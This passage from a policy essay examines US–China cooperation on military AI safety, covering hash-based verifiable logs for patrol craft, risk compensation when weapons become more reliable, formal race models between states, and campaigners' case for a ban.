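3. After a collision, the navy hands over the entries for the relevant five minutes, with their random digits.
4. The rival computes the hashes again and compares them with those it already holds.

If they match, the navy has not altered those entries since it sent the hashes. The rest of the log stays secret. But a match doesn't show that the craft recorded everything or that the original entries were true, and the navy still had up to an hour to forge them. It could shorten that time by sending hashes every minute, but the number of hashes might then reveal when its craft were busy. To hide this, it could send the same number every minute, including some meaningless ones.

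A navy would want most of these records for its own investigations anyway, and the Senate's draft defence bill would require something similar for autonomous weapons. But the records can still reveal too much. For example, if they show how many shots a base's officers can approve in a minute, the rival can work out how many drones would overwhelm them.

Engineers from both countries would have to settle such details, because presidents can't do it at a summit. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), Camp and Bachman of Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, recommend bringing more technical experts into unofficial talks and suggest a role for Sandia's own Cooperative Monitoring Center. The engineers could begin by testing the log scheme on two civilian survey boats, where neither government has much to hide.

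## Whether safety measures make AI weapons more effective and more used

A navy that can prove what its patrol craft did before a collision will probably be readier to send the craft out. Similar worries apply to most safety measures, and they add up to a serious objection to using such measures as a basis for cooperation. The objection contains four claims:

1. Reliability is itself a military capability.
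2. Commanders field a weapon sooner, and use it more, once they trust it.
3. Sharing knowledge about testing helps a rival's weapons programme.
4. Talk of "responsible use" makes weapons look acceptable that governments ought to ban.

### Reliability as military capability

Defence officials and analysts openly say that safety measures make AI weapons more effective. The Pentagon's 2019 AI strategy called for systems that are "resilient, robust, reliable, and secure", and CNAS describes effective testing as aligned with "the goal of fielding superior military capabilities". Suppose an army sends 100 drones against an enemy with plenty of launchers, and each drone that works destroys one launcher. If 60 per cent of the drones work, the army destroys 60 launchers. If better testing raises the figure to 90 per cent, it destroys 90, which would have taken 150 of the old drones. At a hypothetical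 $100,000 per drone, the improvement saves the $5 million price of 50 extra drones in every attack of that size.

The claim is largely right, and it complicates the case for cooperation because premise 1 depends on the same fact. An army willingly tests its drones because testing makes them better at destroying things, and its rival has no reason to welcome that.

Some safety measures add nothing to combat power, and some reduce it. A working abort command doesn't help a drone hit its target. A monitor that keeps the drone within a set area lets some launchers escape, and requiring an officer to approve each attack slows the attacks down. The claim that safety measures make AI weapons more effective is therefore strong for target recognition and guidance, but weak for the means of stopping or confining a weapon.

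Accuracy can also spare civilians. Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, said at the 2026 REAIM summit that well-governed military AI could reduce harm to civilians, partly by "supporting more careful use of force" (UNIDIR, 2026). But Geiss was describing a possibility. A commander with a more accurate weapon might take more care over the same number of attacks, or might make many more attacks.

### Uses times failure rate

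Several scholars expect more attacks. The ICRC blog post *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance* (2024) lists among the risks an "expansive drive" in AI systems themselves, especially those that predict targets. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe warn in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that partial safety advances may persuade governments that AI weapons are safe enough to deploy while substantial risks remain. RAND makes the same point about China in its comparison with better brakes.

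Making a weapon more reliable can increase the total number of unintended engagements if its use grows by a larger factor than its failure rate falls. In a hypothetical example, an army uses a drone 1,000 times and it attacks the wrong object in 2 per cent of uses, causing 20 unintended engagements. Better testing cuts the rate to 0.5 per cent, but commanders now trust the drone and use it 6,000 times, causing 30.

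The break-even point is where the two totals are equal:

U₁ × f₁ = U₂ × f₂

U₂ / U₁ = f₁ / f₂ = 2 / 0.5 = 4

Uses can therefore grow fourfold, to 4,000, before they cancel out the improvement in safety. Smaller improvements are much easier to cancel out. If testing only cuts the rate from 2 to 1.8 per cent, an 11 per cent increase in use is enough. If testing cuts the rate to 0.02 per cent, use would have to grow a hundredfold.

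The result also depends on what the army would have done without the improvement.

| What happens to use | Unintended engagements at 2% | Unintended engagements at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Trust raises it from 1,000 to 6,000 | 20 | 30 |
| Trust raises it from 1,000 to 4,000 | 20 | 20 |
| The army would have used the drone 6,000 times anyway | 120 | 30 |
| Trust raises it to 6,000, and the extra 5,000 attacks replace shelling that hits the wrong object 3% of the time | 170, including the shelling | 30 |

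The last two rows are the strongest case against the claim. In both, commanders use the drone 6,000 times, as the critics fear, but the improvement still prevents most of the mistakes.

The table leaves out two things that favour the critics. Intended attacks rise from 980 to 5,970 in the first row, and anyone who objects to the war, or to machines choosing targets, will count those as harms too. The extra uses may also be in more dangerous places, such as along a rival's coast, where one mistake could matter more than 20 mistakes in an open desert.

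### How much does use respond to reliability?

Two cases suggest that distrust keeps weapons out of use and that greater trust would lead militaries to use them, though the known cases do not all point this way. After trouble in tests, the US Army's SWORDS robots apparently never fired in Iraq. Stafford and colleagues attribute the major powers' restraint over fully autonomous weapons to fear of horrific mistakes, such as killing civilians or accidentally escalating a crisis.

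On the other hand, the US military kept flying during the Second World War despite the danger. It was changing aircraft very quickly, and Stafford and colleagues cite a figure of more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if a competitor's "Terminators" made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". If fast, bad decisions win battles, an army will field the machines that make them without waiting for better ones. Russia's drones without a link to an operator may be an early example. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race with China is also being used to justify abandoning long-established risk thresholds for defence systems.

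Unreliability may limit use when an army has time and an alternative, but much less in a desperate war. If so, better testing would mostly reduce accidents in a major war but could increase use in peacetime, when an accident near a rival's forces is most likely to start a fight. A handful of cases can't show how large either effect is. An army could find out by comparing how often its units flew the same drone before and after a fix, with units still waiting for the fix as a control group. It would have its own reasons to do this, because it wastes money if it pays for a fix that nobody trusts.

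### Models of risk compensation

Economists use the term risk compensation for people taking more risk when an activity becomes safer. According to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, it normally reduces the benefit of seatbelts and bicycle helmets, the usual examples, without eliminating it. Competition strengthens the effect because each side can use the extra safety to get ahead.

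Stafford and colleagues modeled this as a race between two states to deploy a powerful technology. Each state's knowledge rises by chance through three levels. In every period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state at the top level can deploy safely and win. Below that level, deploying a more powerful version raises both the chance of winning and the risk of a disaster that harms both states. Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and −e if it loses, where e lies between 0 and 1 and measures the enmity between the states.

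In one of their examples, e is 0.3 and one state is a level ahead. The states' behaviour depends on the risk that deploying the most powerful available version causes a disaster:

- Above about 20 per cent, both can afford to wait. If the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version.
- Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard waits and the leader deploys the weaker version, but both deploy the most powerful one if they draw level.
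- Below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

If research cuts the risk per deployment from 22 to 16 per cent, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 to about 17 per cent under the example's other settings. Even if the risk per deployment fell to 5 per cent, the chance of disaster would still be slightly higher than where it started.

More safety knowledge therefore raises total risk when states are holding back a weapon because it is too dangerous, and the safety improvement is large enough to persuade them to deploy it but too small to remove most of the danger. If states already deploy the most dangerous version they have, any improvement reduces risk. Bitter rivals are more likely to do this, so *Safety Not Guaranteed* implies, oddly, that sharing safety research is less likely to backfire between enemies than between moderate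 competitors.

It is less clear how often total risk would rise. Modeling Cooperation presents a related model, by an overlapping group of researchers, in which competition can cancel out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. But total risk rises only if the breakthrough helps at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. The group calls this case "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The results may differ partly because Stafford and colleagues give states only a few versions to choose from, so a small change in risk can cause a large change in behaviour.

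Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study a neighbouring question, which is what happens when states learn how capable their rivals are. Each state has a capability x and gives up an amount s, between 0 and 1, for safety, which leaves it with performance k = x − s. State 1 wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

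Here e is the mathematical constant, and m is how decisive a small lead in performance is. The winner deploys the technology and avoids disaster with probability s. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to both.

When m is extremely high, the better performer always wins. If both states also know the gap Δ between their capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1. With η = 0.9, the risk of disaster is zero at a gap of 0.9, 50 per cent at 0.45 and 90 per cent at 0.09. Learning that the race is close can therefore be very dangerous. When m is lower, luck matters more and cutting corners on safety gains less. States are then safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. In the paper's main illustration, the shift from shared knowledge being more dangerous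 to being safer occurs at m = 6.

This paper does not show that safety knowledge raises risk, and its result is more relevant to what rivals should disclose.

Both models describe a race for one decisive technology whose failure would harm everyone. That might fit software that could trigger a nuclear crisis, but it is a poor fit for a drone that mistakes a fuel tanker for a launcher. The models are also weak evidence about how many more drones an army would fly after better tests. They do show that safer technology can lead to more danger even if nobody acts foolishly.

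### Helping a rival's weapons programme

CNAS proposed partly addressing this worry by sharing how the testing bureaucracy works but leaving out technical detail. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of weapons, encouraging other countries to carry them out while keeping its own private.

A stronger answer is that much of the general know-how is already public. Chinese officers can download the Pentagon's testing manual and guidebook, so a seminar on the same material would teach them little.

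A rival's ignorance can also be dangerous in these models. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that is somewhat behind a bitter enemy may gamble on a crude, risky version because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern among people in a laboratory, though they had far less at stake than a defence ministry. But if a state is too far behind to compete, helping it may bring it into the race. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating the result as a general case for helping laggards, and think reducing enmity may work better.

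A leader could also ask for something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works roughly like this, since countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. A similar bargain over military AI would be hard to reach because China and the United States would have to agree on which was behind, and the leader would need to check that the laggard had given up software it could hide on a hard drive.

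The claim is therefore right about test results and known faults, but fairly weak about general methods.

### Whether "responsible use" crowds out a ban

Campaign groups make the most fundamental criticism. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked the commitments in the US Political Declaration "among the weakest of proposals made by any State". Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch said that such declarations "pave the way for a future of automated killing", according to Gizmodo's *Human Rights Watch*. In 2026, Stop Killer Robots told governments at the REAIM summit that "unenforceable guidelines" were not enough (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom went further in a submission to the UN, which called prohibiting the military use of AI "the only responsible path".

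At the 2023 summit, Elke Schwarz argued that responsible AI should include deciding when not to use AI, especially in matters of life and death, according to Opinio Juris' *‘Responsible AI’ in the Military Domain* (2023). This is a fair criticism of most testing rules, which cover whether a weapon works well enough but seldom whether anybody should have it.

The critics could mean that non-binding texts take the place of a treaty, or that they make the weapons seem normal. The first effect is easier to check, and the evidence for it is weak. The United States rejected negotiations on new law in 2018, five years before its declaration, so the declaration can't have caused its opposition. Other countries kept pressing for rules. On 29 October 2026 a UN General Assembly committee adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons for the fourth year in a row, according to Stop Killer Robots. Only 13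 states opposed or abstained on the 2025 resolution, so among the roughly 54 states that endorsed the declaration, most of those that voted must have supported the resolution. But voting for a resolution is much easier than joining a treaty, and some governments may have pressed less hard for a treaty because they could point to the declaration.

It is much harder to tell whether the word "responsible" makes autonomous weapons seem normal, because armies would probably have bought them under any name. The word may also help people inside a defence ministry who want stricter tests. CNAS notes that they can cite an official commitment when they argue with colleagues. It adds that a government whose conduct plainly contradicts its principles can discredit those principles for everyone, which is close to what the campaigners fear.

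The best reply to the campaigners is that a ban without the United States, China and Russia would not govern the weapons most likely to meet in a disputed strait, whereas a modest rule might. But this does not answer their moral argument that a machine should never choose to kill a person, even if it seldom kills the wrong one.

### Which measures restrain anything

The objection applies to some safety measures much more than others.

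| Main effect | Measure | Effect in combat |
|---|---|---|
| Raises performance | Realistic trials of target recognition | More hits and fewer wrong targets |
| Raises performance | Protection against hacking and decoys | The weapon keeps working when an enemy interferes |
| Raises performance | Training operators | Crews get more out of the weapon |
| Lowers accident risk | Abort commands and return to earlier software | Little benefit, and the radio link may reveal the weapon |
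| Lowers accident risk | Hotlines and notices of exercises | Almost none |
| Lowers accident risk | A 60-second pause before jamming or firing | Costly, unless the pause applies only in peacetime |
| Limits use | Human approval of each attack | Fewer attacks per minute |
| Limits use | Areas closed to autonomous craft | No craft where they might be useful |
| Limits use | No nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or submarines | Gives up a possible future weapon |

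The categories overlap. Realistic trials also prevent accidents, and a commander may launch a drone more readily if he knows he can call it back. Even so, the measures that limit use answer claim 2, because they cap the number of uses. In the example, an army whose officers could approve only 2,000 attacks would have 10 unintended engagements at the lower failure rate, however much its commanders trusted the drone. Any cap below 4,000 attacks would keep the total under the original 20. An agreement that combined better testing with a limit on use would therefore avoid most of the problem.

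Governments find limits the hardest safety measure to accept. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, has called the choice a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. A country wants to act responsibly without accepting limits that a less scrupulous enemy could exploit. Realistic trials and operator training don't pose this problem, because they make the country's own forces stronger.

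Anyone who wants cooperation without concessions faces a dilemma. The measures that are easiest to agree on tend to restrain the least, because rivals who consider only measures that take no military advantage from either side will discard most of the ones that would stop a commander from doing something he wanted to do.

There are exceptions, mostly where both sides would rather not use the weapon anyway. The obvious one is human control of nuclear launch. CNAS also suggested banning uncrewed aircraft and submarines that carry nuclear weapons. As far as it knew, no country had deployed any in 2021. These promises restrain governments little at first, but they could rule out a weapon that a government later wants, and it would then be tempted to leave the agreement.

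The disputed border between China and India in the Himalayas is a better exception. The two countries made agreements in 1996 and 2005 that discouraged the use of firearms there. The agreements did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but both sides generally avoided firing, which CNAS thinks probably reduced the number of deaths. The agreements limited the use of weapons that soldiers had and could have fired, in a place where neither government wanted a war.

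Rules for uncrewed patrol craft could work in a similar way. Two navies might agree to keep no more than ten each in a disputed strait in peacetime. Satellites and passing ships could count the craft on the surface, and the limit would apply where a mistake is most dangerous. Each navy would lose little by agreeing because it could send more craft at the start of a war, though the other would probably see them coming. The agreement would not make a war less destructive.
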